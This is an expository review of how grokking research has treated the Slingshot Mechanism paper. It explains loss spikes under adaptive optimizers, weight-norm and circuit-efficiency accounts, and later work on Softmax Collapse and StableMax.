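# How grokking research received Vimal Thilak's Slingshot Mechanism

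## Grokking and what the Slingshot paper claimed in 2022

Grokking is a jump in a neural network's accuracy on unseen examples that comes long after the network has fitted its training data perfectly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described it that January in *Grokking*, a paper from OpenAI. Five months later, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), a group at Apple, reported in *The Slingshot Mechanism* that networks which grok without explicit regularization also go through repeated spikes in their training loss. The group suggested that the spikes help the network generalize, or do well on examples outside its training set. Researchers have since disputed both what sets off the spikes and whether grokking needs them.

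### Grokking on arithmetic tables

Power and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in tables of binary operations. One table was division modulo 97, where a ÷ b is the number c for which b × c leaves the same remainder as a on division by 97. For example, 1 ÷ 2 = 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol that doesn't indicate its size or order, and it can memorize its training entries without learning anything about division.

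With half the table as training data, training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps (a step is one update of the weights). Accuracy on the held-out half, the validation accuracy, barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On a second task, composing permutations of five objects, removing one percentage point of training data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50% when the training share was around 25 to 30%. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves tended to rise together, without grokking.

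Power and colleagues used the same permutation task to compare training methods, including added noise, dropout, different learning rates and weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step. Weight decay helped most, more than halving the data the network needed compared with most of the alternatives, and they used it in most of their experiments. They switched it off in their well-known division run to show how late generalization can begin. The most famous picture of grokking therefore shows a network with no explicit regularizer, so something else must explain its late jump. Power and colleagues conjectured that noise in training drives networks toward flatter regions of the loss surface, where small changes in the weights affect the loss less. In a preliminary check on the permutation task, sharper solutions tended to have lower validation accuracy (a rank correlation of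 −0.80).

### Loss, optimizer and number format

A classifier gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. The logit margin measures how far the correct logit is above the rest. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) defines it as the correct logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the others, so the loss for one example is exactly log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin. A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 and a margin of 10 gives a loss of 0.000045, though the network's answer is right in both cases. The loss can therefore keep falling after accuracy reaches 100%, and the easy way to lower it is to make the logits bigger.

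Adam, the optimizer in nearly all of these experiments, comes from Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*. For each weight it keeps a running average of the gradient, m̂, and a running average of the squared gradient, v̂, known as the second moment. The update is

θ ← θ − μ · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

where θ is the weight, μ the learning rate and ε a small constant with a default of 10⁻⁸. Because of the division, the size of the gradient largely cancels out. At μ = 0.001, a steady gradient of 0.01 and a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ both move a weight by about 0.001 per step. Only when the gradient gets down to the neighborhood of ε does the step shrink; at a gradient of 10⁻⁸ it is half of μ.

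*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) separated weight decay from this division and introduced the version of Adam called AdamW. Power and colleagues usually used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, so each step shrank every weight by 0.1% in addition to the Adam update.

Computers carry out this arithmetic at limited precision. The common float32 format keeps 24 significant binary digits, and float64 keeps 53. In float32, adding a number smaller than about 10⁻⁷ to 1 leaves 1 unchanged, which Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) call an absorption error in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. The 2022 explanation of the spikes does not depend on rounding, but Hanqing Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) later proposed it as a rival cause in *Grokking or Glitching?*

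### One slingshot, step by step

Thilak and colleagues reused the division task and setup almost unchanged. Their transformer had two layers and about 450,000 trainable parameters. They trained it with Adam on batches of 512 examples, using a learning rate of 0.001, zero weight decay and ε = 10⁻⁸. Training accuracy was high by around step 300, but validation accuracy began to improve only after 100,000 steps. Validation loss fell, climbed again and then dropped quickly toward zero.

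The authors also recorded the norm, or overall size, of the weights in the final classification layer, and how much each layer's output features changed from one step to the next, relative to their size. Over time, the last-layer norm repeatedly rose and leveled off, and they called each full cycle a Slingshot Effect.

A round begins when the network already classifies every training example correctly and the loss is very low. The last-layer norm then grows fast while the features hardly change, so the network becomes more confident. Suddenly it misclassifies training examples and the training loss spikes. At the same moment, the norm stops growing and the features start to change rapidly. During the plateau that follows, the training loss fluctuates and the features keep changing. Validation accuracy typically takes a step up around the switch from growth to plateau. After the plateau, the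 norm starts growing again.

The timing of the feature change is the paper's best argument for a link between spikes and generalization. Scaling up the last layer lowers the training loss without changing any answers, so a network has little chance to improve on held-out entries while it is mainly growing its norm. If features change mainly around the spikes, one would expect validation accuracy to change then too. But this doesn't show that only a spike can make the features change.

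### Changing ε, the optimizer and the data

Thilak and his co-authors expected slingshots to vanish for large enough ε, since ε matters most when gradients are tiny. They reran the division experiment at 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. Smaller values gave more slingshot cycles and earlier grokking. At 10⁻⁵ there were no slingshots, and the network showed no sign of generalizing after 500,000 updates. They then varied ε over several arithmetic operations and training splits and found a similar pattern. Their plot of those runs includes a category for slingshots without grokking, so even by their own account a slingshot does not guarantee grokking.

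This is suggestive, but raising ε does more than remove the spikes. If a weight's gradient stays at 10⁻⁸ late in training and the learning rate is 0.001, the weight moves by 0.0005 per step when ε is 10⁻⁸ and by about 0.000001 when ε is 10⁻⁵, some five hundred times less. A run at the larger value therefore loses both its spikes and most of its late learning speed, and the sweep does not show which loss kept the network from generalizing. The same doubt applies to another of their measurements. The weights below the classifier moved further from their starting point in runs with slingshots, but those were again the runs with small ε.

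Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has no per-weight division, produced no slingshots. Thilak and colleagues trained the transformer on the division task using SGD with momentum for 1.5 million steps, three times the number allotted to the Adam runs, at learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. They saw neither spikes nor generalization. In six-layer linear networks trained on 200 images, AdamW and RMSProp (a relative of Adam) produced the cycles but gradient descent did not.

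Adagrad is also an adaptive optimizer, but the authors could not find slingshots with it. A plausible reason is its divisor, which Kingma and Ba write as the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients. That sum can only grow, whereas Adam's running average falls again when gradients become small. However, slingshots do not require a long memory of past gradients. They still appeared on a synthetic dataset with both of Adam's averaging constants set to zero, which makes each step depend only on the current gradient.

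The appendix shows slingshots and generalization on 18 algorithmic datasets, but these are not fully independent, since they come from seven operations modulo 97 at different training splits. The image experiments extend the evidence beyond algorithmic data. A Vision Transformer, which applies the transformer design to pictures, went through five clear cycles on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Convolutional and fully connected networks also went through clear cycles on 200 images. The useful range of ε depended on the task. On the synthetic data, the best validation accuracy came at ε = 10⁻⁵ in a run with slingshots, although the same value had removed them from the division transformer.

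To test whether loss spikes help with image classification, the authors trained Vision Transformers on 10,000 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images at three learning rates and noted when each run reached its best test accuracy. This was usually after the first slingshot had begun, but for some combinations of learning rate and training-set size it was before. The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the spikes, because any accuracy that rises slowly with longer training will peak late, whatever the loss does.

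### The curvature hypothesis

Thilak and his coauthors argued that a network that has fitted its data perfectly can still be thrown off course because the norm of its weights grows until the loss surface becomes strongly curved. At that point, they said, Adam amplifies small gradients and flings the weights into a different region.

Thilak and colleagues borrowed the reasoning from Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. On a bowl-shaped loss ½ax², with curvature a, each step of gradient descent with learning rate μ multiplies the distance x from the minimum by 1 − μa. If a is above 2/μ, that factor is below −1, so each step moves the weight across the bowl to a point further from the minimum. In real networks trained with full-batch gradient descent, Cohen and colleagues found that the largest curvature tends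 to rise to about 2/μ and then hover there, a regime they called the Edge of Stability.

Thilak and colleagues redid the calculation for a stripped-down adaptive step, μg/(|g| + ε), where g is the gradient. In one dimension the factor becomes

1 − μa / (a|x| + ε)

which is most dangerous close to the minimum, where a|x| vanishes and 1 − μa/ε remains. The factor stays between −1 and 1 everywhere if a is below 2ε/μ. Their version covers any number of dimensions and puts the same limit on the largest curvature; below it, convergence is guaranteed.

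At μ = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the curvature limit is 0.00002. For gradient descent at the same learning rate it is 2,000, a hundred million times higher. At a curvature of 0.00001, which is under the limit, the factor near the minimum is 1 − 1 = 0, so the weight lands almost exactly at the minimum. At a curvature of 0.00004 the factor is 1 − 4 = −3, so a weight that starts very close to the minimum overshoots to three times the distance on the other side. It keeps overshooting and ends up bouncing between +0.00025 and −0.00025. Raising ε to 10⁻⁵ raises the limit to 0.02, which is why the authors predicted that a larger ε would remove the spikes.

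The bouncing weight in the toy model does not behave like a slingshot. Each step is smaller than μ, so the error stays bounded, and there is no long, quiet build-up followed by a spike. The condition guarantees convergence below the limit but does not predict what a deep network will do above it.

*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) gives a fuller condition that better explains the timing. Adam without momentum is stable when the largest curvature, after each weight's row of the Hessian is divided by √v̂ + ε, is below 2/μ, where μ is the learning rate. If √v̂ is 0.0001 for all weights and the learning rate is 0.001, training is stable up to a curvature of about 0.2. As the gradients shrink, this limit falls toward 2ε/μ, or 0.00002 for ε = 10⁻⁸. A network can therefore become unstable late in training even if the curvature of its loss doesn't increase.

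For direct evidence, Thilak and colleagues measured the curvature along the direction of each update on modular addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It peaked briefly whenever the norm went from growth to plateau. That fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit a spike with some other cause. Cohen and colleagues had already noted that under cross-entropy the curvature usually drops at the end of training, because confident predictions flatten the loss. With two classes, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is δ(1 − δ), where δ is the probability left on the wrong class. It rises from about a millionth when δ is a millionth to a quarter when δ is one half. Any event that destroys the network's confidence will raise this quantity, so a curvature peak at the spike is little evidence of whether the curvature or the spike came first.

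### Five claims and the authors' own doubts

The paper amounts to five claims, which later work has treated very differently:

1. The cycles are widespread across network designs and datasets.
2. Only adaptive optimizers produce them.
3. High curvature of the loss surface causes them.
4. Without regularization, grokking needs them.
5. They are a useful bias of adaptive optimizers toward solutions that generalize.

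The authors presented the third claim as a hypothesis. They stated the fourth more strongly, writing that grokking "almost exclusively happens at the onset of Slingshots" and is absent without them. An expanded journal version, *The Slingshot Effect* (2024), still links grokking to Slingshots. But their experiments compare runs that differ in ε or in the whole optimizer, and none removes the spikes while keeping the rest of training the same.

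The paper itself contains much of the evidence against the fifth claim. With weight decay, the transformer generalized about as well on division, and much sooner. Normalization also worked. Thilak and colleagues rescaled both the classifier weights and the features entering the classifier to length one, then divided the resulting scores by a constant, the temperature. At a temperature of 0.25, the network fitted the division data, trained stably and still grokked, although some instability returned very late on subtraction. Both methods keep norms from growing without limit, which the team conceded "may be the most important factor for improving generalization". If so, a slingshot is one way to halt norm growth, but it disrupts training more than weight decay or normalization does.

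Thilak and coauthors were inconsistent about how weight decay affects stability. In the main text, they describe a regime in which the regularized model "does not become unstable". In Appendix C.1, which covers weight decay values from 0 to 1, they again report that slingshots and the long delay disappear as weight decay gets stronger, but they point to instability in the loss and accuracy curves and conclude that weight decay does not reduce it. The appendix is closer to the data, so the safer reading is that weight decay removes the regular cycles but leaves some irregular jumps.

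The authors also admitted that they had no satisfactory theory of the effect, so they gave no rigorous mathematical definition of it. In the 2022 paper, they identified slingshots on plots by the norm growth, the spike and the plateau. Later researchers can therefore disagree over whether a given loss spike counts as a slingshot.

The paper ends with two open questions. The first is what makes the weight norm stop growing when the plateau begins. The second is whether there are better ways to get the generalization without relying on what the paper calls "this accidental training instability".

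## Are the spikes needed? Weight norm and weight decay, 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and 2024, the leading explanations of grokking used the size of a network's weights and its circuits, the internal mechanisms that turn inputs into logits, rather than slingshots. Researchers mostly trained with weight decay, whereas Thilak and colleagues had linked grokking to spikes only in training without it. Much of this work cites the slingshot paper in passing without testing its claims.

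### Setting the weight norm by hand

In *Omnigrok*, Ziming Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced the delay in grokking to weights that are too large. They studied how the losses depend on the weight norm by rescaling the weights to a chosen norm after each training step, so that training could change only their direction. The training loss, plotted against the norm, is L-shaped. It is high for small norms, then drops close to zero and stays there. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point in a band of norms known as the Goldilocks zone.

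A network that starts above this band can fit its training data and stay there. In the authors' account, the training gradient then almost vanishes and weight decay does the rest, slowly shrinking the weights until they reach the zone. With learning rate μ and weight decay γ, going from norm w₀ to the Goldilocks value w_c takes about

ln(w₀ / w_c) / (μγ)

steps. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, halving the norm takes about 700 steps. At a weight decay of 0.1 it takes about 7,000. The argument suits plain gradient descent better than Adam, whose steps stay large even when gradients are small. Still, the predicted scaling held up under AdamW. On modular addition, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to weight decay over roughly two orders of magnitude.

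The first test of the idea used a small "student" network that learned to imitate a "teacher" of the same design from 100 examples. When the student started with weights at half the usual size, it generalized quickly whatever the weight decay. When the weights started at twice the usual size, it failed to generalize without weight decay, generalized slowly at a weight decay of 0.03, and generalized faster at 1.

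They then produced grokking on ordinary data by using few training examples and enlarging the initial weights. With 1,000 of the 60,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, test accuracy improved long after the network had fitted its training set. With 1,000 film reviews and initial weights at six times the usual size, a network overfitted within 100 steps and began to generalize around step 1,000, though the jump was less sharp. On a molecular dataset, with 200 training examples and initial weights at three times the usual size, test loss fell sharply around step 10,000. That run used no weight decay, and they attributed the drop to some implicit regularization that they did not identify.

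Arithmetic tasks do not need the starting norm enlarged. Ziming Liu and colleagues attributed this to how the network represents numbers. The number of cases its later layers have to tell apart grows like p, the size of the number system, if the numbers are arranged in a useful order, and like p² if the arrangement is arbitrary. The ordinary starting norm suits the arbitrary arrangement and is too large for the useful one.

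They could also eliminate grokking by fixing the weight norm. A one-layer transformer trained normally on addition modulo 113 showed the usual delay. Its norm rose to a peak during overfitting, then fell below its starting value as the network generalized. When they instead held the norm at 0.8 times the standard starting value throughout the run, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

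This experiment supports Thilak and colleagues' concession that restraining norm growth may matter most for generalization. It goes further than their own normalization experiment, which fixed the length of the classifier weights and features and still produced a delay. But an explanation based on shrinking weights doesn't obviously apply to slingshot runs, where the last-layer norm climbs in steps and validation accuracy tends to improve along the way. The MNIST and molecule experiments also differ in using squared error, which doesn't keep falling as logits grow once the network has fitted the data. Ziming Liu and colleagues did not test slingshots, but they listed them among earlier explanations and wrote that their own conclusion "does not necessarily negate" the slingshot explanation.

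### A circuit that forms before the jump

Weight norm reveals little about what a network is learning while its test accuracy stays flat. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues determined what one small network was learning by working out its algorithm from its weights.

They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and a weight decay of 1. Every step used the whole training set, so one epoch was one step. The network fitted its training data early and generalized after around 10,000 epochs.

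The trained network turns each number into an angle and adds numbers by adding angles. For a frequency k, it represents a number a by the sine and cosine of 2πka/113. It combines the values for a and b into the sine and cosine for a + b, then gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The right answer scores 1. With one frequency, the best wrong answer scores about 0.998, so the network adds the scores from five frequencies. The right answer gets the maximum score at all five, while wrong answers score high at some and low at others.

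Knowing the five frequencies gave the team two ways to follow the circuit during training:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the components of the logits that the addition circuit uses remain. It falls as the circuit gets better.
- Excluded loss is the training loss after removing those components. A network that has memorized its examples hardly needs them, so the loss stays low. It rises once the network relies on the circuit.

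During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized. Training loss and excluded loss both fell, while restricted loss stayed high. The circuit formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall during this phase, although ordinary training and test loss barely moved. Test loss dropped suddenly only in the cleanup phase, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. The sum of squared weights fell sharply at the same time, which the team interpreted as weight decay removing the leftover memorization.

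So the jump in test accuracy came thousands of steps after the network had begun building the circuit that makes it generalize. This weakens the slingshot paper's argument from timing. Even if accuracy jumps at a spike, the circuit behind it may have been growing for a long time. The group found a little evidence for this in a network that did have slingshots, a two-layer version of their transformer, where excluded loss again changed fairly smoothly before grokking. They plotted only one random seed, and that network had weight decay, so the result may not carry over to the 2022 runs.

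### Does grokking without slingshots refute the 2022 claim?

Nanda and colleagues addressed slingshots directly in an appendix. Many of their one-layer networks grokked with no slingshots, and they concluded that the spikes are unnecessary when there is weight decay or some other regularization. Their main setup differed from the 2022 division run in almost every respect that might matter:

| | Thilak and colleagues, 2022 | Nanda and colleagues |
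|---|---|---|
| Task | Division modulo 97 | Addition modulo 113 |
| Transformer layers | 2 | 1 |
| Examples per step | 512 | All training examples |
| Weight decay | 0 | 1 |
| Start of generalization | After 100,000 steps | Around 10,000 steps |
| Slingshots | Yes | No |

The two results are compatible because the 2022 claim covers only training without explicit regularization. The later work rules out the broader claim, often attributed to the paper, that slingshots explain grokking in general.

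Nanda and colleagues came closest to testing the narrower claim in a run without weight decay. The model did not grok, and excluded loss did not rise, so the addition circuit apparently never formed. When they replaced weight decay with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, all three seeds grokked at dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.5. No run grokked when they instead used a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

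They took this as evidence that grokking on their task requires regularization, but the run may have been too short. Weaker weight decay delays grokking, and Nanda found separately that a network with a weight decay of 0.01 took about 60 times as long as one with a weight decay of 1. If the unregularized run had the standard length of 40,000 epochs, it ended well before the point at which the 2022 division network began to generalize. (The paper's own figures for this delay seem to be swapped. It reports slower grokking with less weight decay, but gives about 3,000 epochs for a weight decay of 0.3 and 20,000 for 3.0.) Prieto and colleagues later got unregularized networks to grok in settings where such networks previously had not, partly by using higher numerical precision.

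In the 2023 appendix, the group had already produced slingshots in a one-layer transformer by lowering the precision of the loss calculation. They suggested that many gradients then round to zero, which makes the remaining gradients very unequal in size and disrupts the adaptive optimizer.

Nanda had worked out a more specific version before the paper appeared. In float32, the smallest nonzero loss that the standard log-softmax calculation can return is about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. When a memorized example's loss falls below that scale, the loss and its gradient can round to zero, which effectively removes the example from the training set. The network keeps adjusting to the other examples and may worsen its answer to this one. Because Adam averages past gradients, the harmful updates continue long enough to cause a spike. Converting the logits to float64 before the log-softmax removed the slingshots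 from the main one-layer setup, and undoing the conversion brought them back.

That experiment tests the cause of the spikes much better than changing ε does, because it leaves the optimizer alone. It was also easy to miss, and Nanda warned that float32 did not fully explain the spikes, since milder and rarer ones remained with small batches even in float64. Rounding was not tested more fully until 2026.

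The two-layer transformers had significant slingshots despite a weight decay of 1, so weight decay does not reliably prevent them. If those runs also computed their loss in float64, something other than rounding in the softmax must have set off the spikes.

Nanda and colleagues speculated that in unregularized training, the slingshot spikes act as an implicit regularizer, favoring the simpler, generalizing solution over memorization.

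### Efficient circuits

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) combined the two lines of work in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. They proposed that grokking happens when a network learns an inefficient memorizing circuit quickly and an efficient generalizing circuit slowly, and weight decay then shifts weight from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one. In their toy simulation, the memorizing circuit needs twice the norm to produce the same logits, so its squared-norm penalty is four times as large.

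Memorizing another example takes extra weight, but a circuit that performs addition already covers it. Memorizing should therefore take less weight than addition when the training set is below a critical size. "Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" predicted from this that grokking can go backwards. In its experiments, networks trained on the complete addition table modulo 113 until they generalized, and then continued training on a small part of it. Test accuracy collapsed to near zero when that part was below a certain size, and this threshold was almost the same at different strengths of weight decay.

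They also looked for partial grokking near the critical size. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six improved late and ended with clearly intermediate test accuracy.

These predictions are unusually good for a theory of grokking, and they don't involve spikes. Varma and colleagues mention the slingshot paper mainly to distinguish their account from it, writing that theirs applies "even where there are no slingshots or oscillations", as in most of their experiments. But in the run they chose to illustrate partial grokking, test accuracy spiked several times and training loss kept fluctuating, which they left for future work.

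They called the theory's dependence on weight decay its biggest limitation, because Power and colleagues and Thilak and colleagues had both seen grokking without it. They guessed that a second force, perhaps an implicit bias of gradient descent, also favors efficient circuits and adds to the effect of weight decay. Slingshots could be part of such a force, but nothing in these experiments shows that they are.

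### The 2024 journal version

Thilak and colleagues published an expanded version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. In the title, "Slingshot Mechanism" became "Slingshot Effect", and the subtitle changed from an empirical study of adaptive optimizers and grokking to "A Late-Stage Optimization Anomaly in Adaptive Gradient Methods". The new abstract describes the instability first and presents grokking as a further observation.

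That is a sensible change of emphasis, since the cycles are better established than their role in generalization. The claim about grokking changed less. "Almost exclusively" became "predominantly", but the authors still write that grokking is absent without the effect. The new wording also adds "even in the absence of explicit regularization", which makes the claim sound broader than it did in 2022. The broader claim is wrong, because the weight-decay experiments had already produced grokking without slingshots. The claim is defensible only for unregularized training.

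The authors also kept the idea that slingshots reveal a surprising bias of adaptive optimizers, and called for new theory to explain it.

### Do spikes help on sparse parity?

Spikes could help grokking without being necessary for it. The best evidence that they help comes from informal experiments on sparse parity, where a network receives a string of 40 bits and must predict whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. It has to learn which three bits matter from 9,880 possible combinations.

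The experimenters trained small networks with one hidden layer, using AdamW and cross-entropy. Over 100 runs, they compared the change in test loss across each slingshot with the change over equally long stretches of training without one. The median log ratio was −0.438 with a slingshot and −0.039 without. If these are natural logarithms, test loss fell by about 35% across a slingshot and 4% otherwise. The difference was statistically significant.

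They then tested whether the direction of the jump matters by moving the weights the same distance in a random direction, starting just before a slingshot. The median log ratio was −0.369, a fall of about 31%, and the difference from real slingshots was not significant. On this evidence, being pushed out of a memorizing solution helps, but there is little sign that the direction of Adam's jump matters.

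Another experiment came closer to the comparison missing from the 2022 paper. The researchers reset AdamW's running averages just before slingshots were due, which softened the spikes without changing the optimizer for the rest of training. In the run they showed, test loss ended significantly higher than in the same run without resets. This suggests that the spikes help, though it is only one example and a reset itself disturbs training.

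### Spikes without a softmax

Some of the sparse-parity networks used hinge loss instead of cross-entropy. With the correct answer y written as +1 or −1 and the network's output as ŷ, hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − yŷ)

The loss is exactly zero once the output is on the correct side by at least 1. The networks still had spikes, which rounding in a softmax cannot have caused because there is no softmax.

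In this explanation, the network has reached zero loss on every training example, so its gradients are zero and both of Adam's running averages decay. The average gradient shrinks by 10% per step and the second moment by only 0.1%, but after thousands of steps both are tiny. AdamW's weight decay doesn't depend on these averages, so it keeps shrinking the weights. Eventually the outputs become so small that some example falls short of the required margin, and a gradient g appears.

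At that moment the average gradient is about 0.1g and the second moment about 0.001g². Ignoring ε, the update is

μ × 0.1g / √(0.001g²) ≈ 3.2μ

in size, roughly three times an ordinary step. If the next gradients point the same way, the steps get larger still, reaching about 6.6μ after a dozen steps with a constant gradient. Since the weights were too small, the push makes them larger, and it can throw the network well past the point where the loss would have been zero again. Twice in one run, the network hit the edge of the zero-loss region without a slingshot, possibly because the second moment had not yet decayed enough.

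With cross-entropy, the gradient never reaches zero in exact arithmetic, but it can become small enough for the second moment to decay in much the same way. The experimenters saw similar large steps with this loss and thought that part of the explanation carried over.

Shrinkage of the weights by weight decay cannot be the main explanation for the 2022 division run, which used no weight decay. The experimenters found no slingshots with plain Adam in the hinge-loss setting, and they could not reproduce the reported slingshots with weight decay or both averaging constants set to zero. They suggested that several late-training instabilities might look alike on a loss curve.

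The weight norm gives some reason to agree. In the 2022 cycle, the last-layer norm grows rapidly before the spike and levels off at the spike. In the hinge-loss networks, weight decay shrinks the weights during the quiet period, and the norm jumps during the spike. The experimenters called any loss spike with a sudden rise in norm a slingshot, so their results show that spikes can occur without a softmax, but they don't show that the cycles Thilak and colleagues described can occur without one.

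## Softmax Collapse and how rounding stops grokking, 2025

Explanations based on weight norm and circuits leave open why networks so often fail to grok without weight decay. Prieto and colleagues at Imperial College London offered an answer at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025. After a network has fitted its training data, its logits keep growing until float32 rounds the remaining error to zero, and part of the gradient becomes exactly zero. They argue that many unregularized networks would go on to generalize if rounding did not stop them.

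### How the gradient disappears

Just above 1, neighboring float32 numbers are 2⁻²³ apart, or about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. Prieto and colleagues use this gap as the threshold for absorption error, below which adding a number to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Maaz, 2026) gives a more exact threshold of half the gap, 2⁻²⁴ or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, because computers normally round the sum to the nearest available number.

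Cross-entropy involves this kind of sum all the time. To avoid overflow, standard software first subtracts the largest logit from all the logits. If the network is right, the correct class's exponential becomes e⁰ = 1 and the others add up to e⁻ᵐ, where m is the logit margin. The software then computes

loss = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

correct-class gradient = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 1

In float32, when e⁻ᵐ is below 2⁻²⁴, 1 + e⁻ᵐ rounds to 1 and both results are exactly zero. This is called Softmax Collapse, and it begins at a margin of 24 × ln 2 ≈ 16.6 in float32 and 53 × ln 2 ≈ 36.7 in float64. The simpler 2⁻²³ threshold gives 15.9 for float32.

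Barron and colleagues use an example with three classes and logits of 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is correct. Subtracting the largest logit gives 0, −18 and −18. Since e⁻¹⁸ is about 1.52 × 10⁻⁸, the two wrong classes together contribute 3.05 × 10⁻⁸, which is below the threshold.

| | Exact arithmetic | Float32 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of exponentials | 1.0000000305 | 1 |
| Loss | 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
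| Gradient, correct class | −3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gradient, each wrong class | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ |

The wrong-class gradients stay nonzero because the software computes them without subtracting 1, and float32 can store numbers as small as about 10⁻³⁸. The three gradients add up to zero in exact arithmetic, but not in float32.

With logits of 8, −8 and −8, the wrong classes contribute 2.25 × 10⁻⁷. Float32 gives a slightly high loss of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, and the correct-class gradient is still nonzero. A small gain in confidence is enough to reduce that gradient to zero.

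### Why the logits grow that far

If a network gives the correct class a logit of 2 and two wrong classes a logit of 0, the loss is 0.24. Doubling all three logits lowers the loss to 0.036 without changing the network's answer. If one of the other two classes had been correct, doubling would have raised the loss from 2.24 to 4.04. Scaling up the logits therefore reliably lowers the training loss only once the network gets every training example right.

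Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimization, defined as any change to the weights that multiplies all the logits by the same factor, greater than 1, and lowers the loss. In many networks without bias terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the logits by c to the power L, where L is the number of layers. In a network with three layers of weights, making every weight 26% larger doubles the logits. This rule doesn't hold exactly in networks with bias terms, but scaling up the last layer still multiplies all the logits by the same factor.

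The group measured how closely training updates pointed along the existing weights. After the networks had fitted their data, the cosine similarity in the output layers reached 0.9, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Most of each update to those layers therefore enlarged the existing weights, which made the network more confident in answers it already gave. They argue that this is why generalization takes so long, and that the growth continues until it causes Softmax Collapse.

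Grokking tasks are especially prone to Softmax Collapse because they are easy to memorize. In the usual setup for addition modulo 113, each input is a string of 226 digits, all zeros except for two ones that mark the numbers to add. When Prieto and colleagues instead gave each number a random 14-digit binary code, training and test accuracy rose together without regularization. They concluded that the shorter codes made memorization harder. The delay between memorization and generalization therefore depends on how the inputs are encoded as well as on the arithmetic.

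### Learning stops when collapse begins

For the main test, the group trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on addition modulo 113. They used AdamW without weight decay, trained on the full training set at every step and recorded the share of examples in collapse. Test accuracy stayed at chance when they trained on 40% of the addition table. With more data, it began to rise but stopped when collapse set in. Computing the softmax in float64 delayed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further, while float16 made the collapse happen sooner and lowered the final accuracy.

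The precision comparison is strong evidence because the data, network and optimizer stay the same. The evidence is weaker for the smallest training set, where even float64 did not produce grokking. "Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" explains this failure by arguing that float64 only postpones collapse, and that with so little data, collapse occurs before the network makes any progress on the test set.

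They also tried to induce collapse in a network that was generalizing. From epoch 6,000 onward, they multiplied the correct class's logits by zero, which removes the correct-class gradient. Learning stopped, much as it had in the runs that collapsed on their own. But this intervention is harsher than natural collapse because it also changes the wrong-class gradients. For example, it turns logits of 9, −9 and −9 into 0, −9 and −9, which raises each wrong-class gradient from about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The result is therefore consistent with the theory but doesn't show that the missing correct-class gradient alone stopped learning.

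Collapse does not depend on Adam. It also stopped generalization under SGD when the group divided the learning rate by the size of the gradient, which kept the steps from shrinking during training.

One odd result suggests that zero loss does not itself stop learning. When the group replaced PyTorch's built-in log-softmax with a simple version of their own, networks kept learning after the loss had reached exactly zero. They attributed this to how PyTorch computes gradients for functions that have no hand-written gradient formula.

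### StableMax and the rising norm

If collapse prevents grokking, then a loss that avoids it should let unregularized networks grok. Prieto and colleagues built one by replacing the exponential in softmax with a function they called StableMax:

s(x) = x + 1 if x is at least 0

s(x) = 1 / (1 − x) if x is below 0

StableMax converts logits of 9, −9 and −9 to 10, 0.1 and 0.1. The correct class gets a probability of 98%, and the loss is 0.02, compared with 0.00000003 under softmax. If the logits have the form z, −z and −z, softmax collapses in float32 when z reaches about 8.7. With StableMax, the same collapse would occur at a z of about 5,800.

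With StableMax and no weight decay, the network grokked on three common tasks, including modular addition trained on 40% of the table, where it had stayed at chance with ordinary cross-entropy. Adding a penalty on the size of the logits also produced grokking, as did replacing the exponential with a quadratic approximation. Dividing the logits by 100,000 before the softmax only delayed collapse. Label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class below 1, prevented collapse, but the network never generalized fully.

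However, StableMax does more than remove a rounding error. In the example above, its gradient on the correct logit is about 0.002, whereas softmax would give 0.00000003 even in exact arithmetic. The experiment shows that an unregularized network can grok with a different loss, but it doesn't show that rounding alone prevented grokking under cross-entropy. Barron and colleagues later compared StableMax with a version of softmax that fixes the rounding without changing the function. StableMax is also a poor general replacement for softmax. In the 2025 experiments, it lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a large image dataset, from 69.3% to 65.9%, and top-five accuracy on a language-modeling task from 60.5% to 51.9%.

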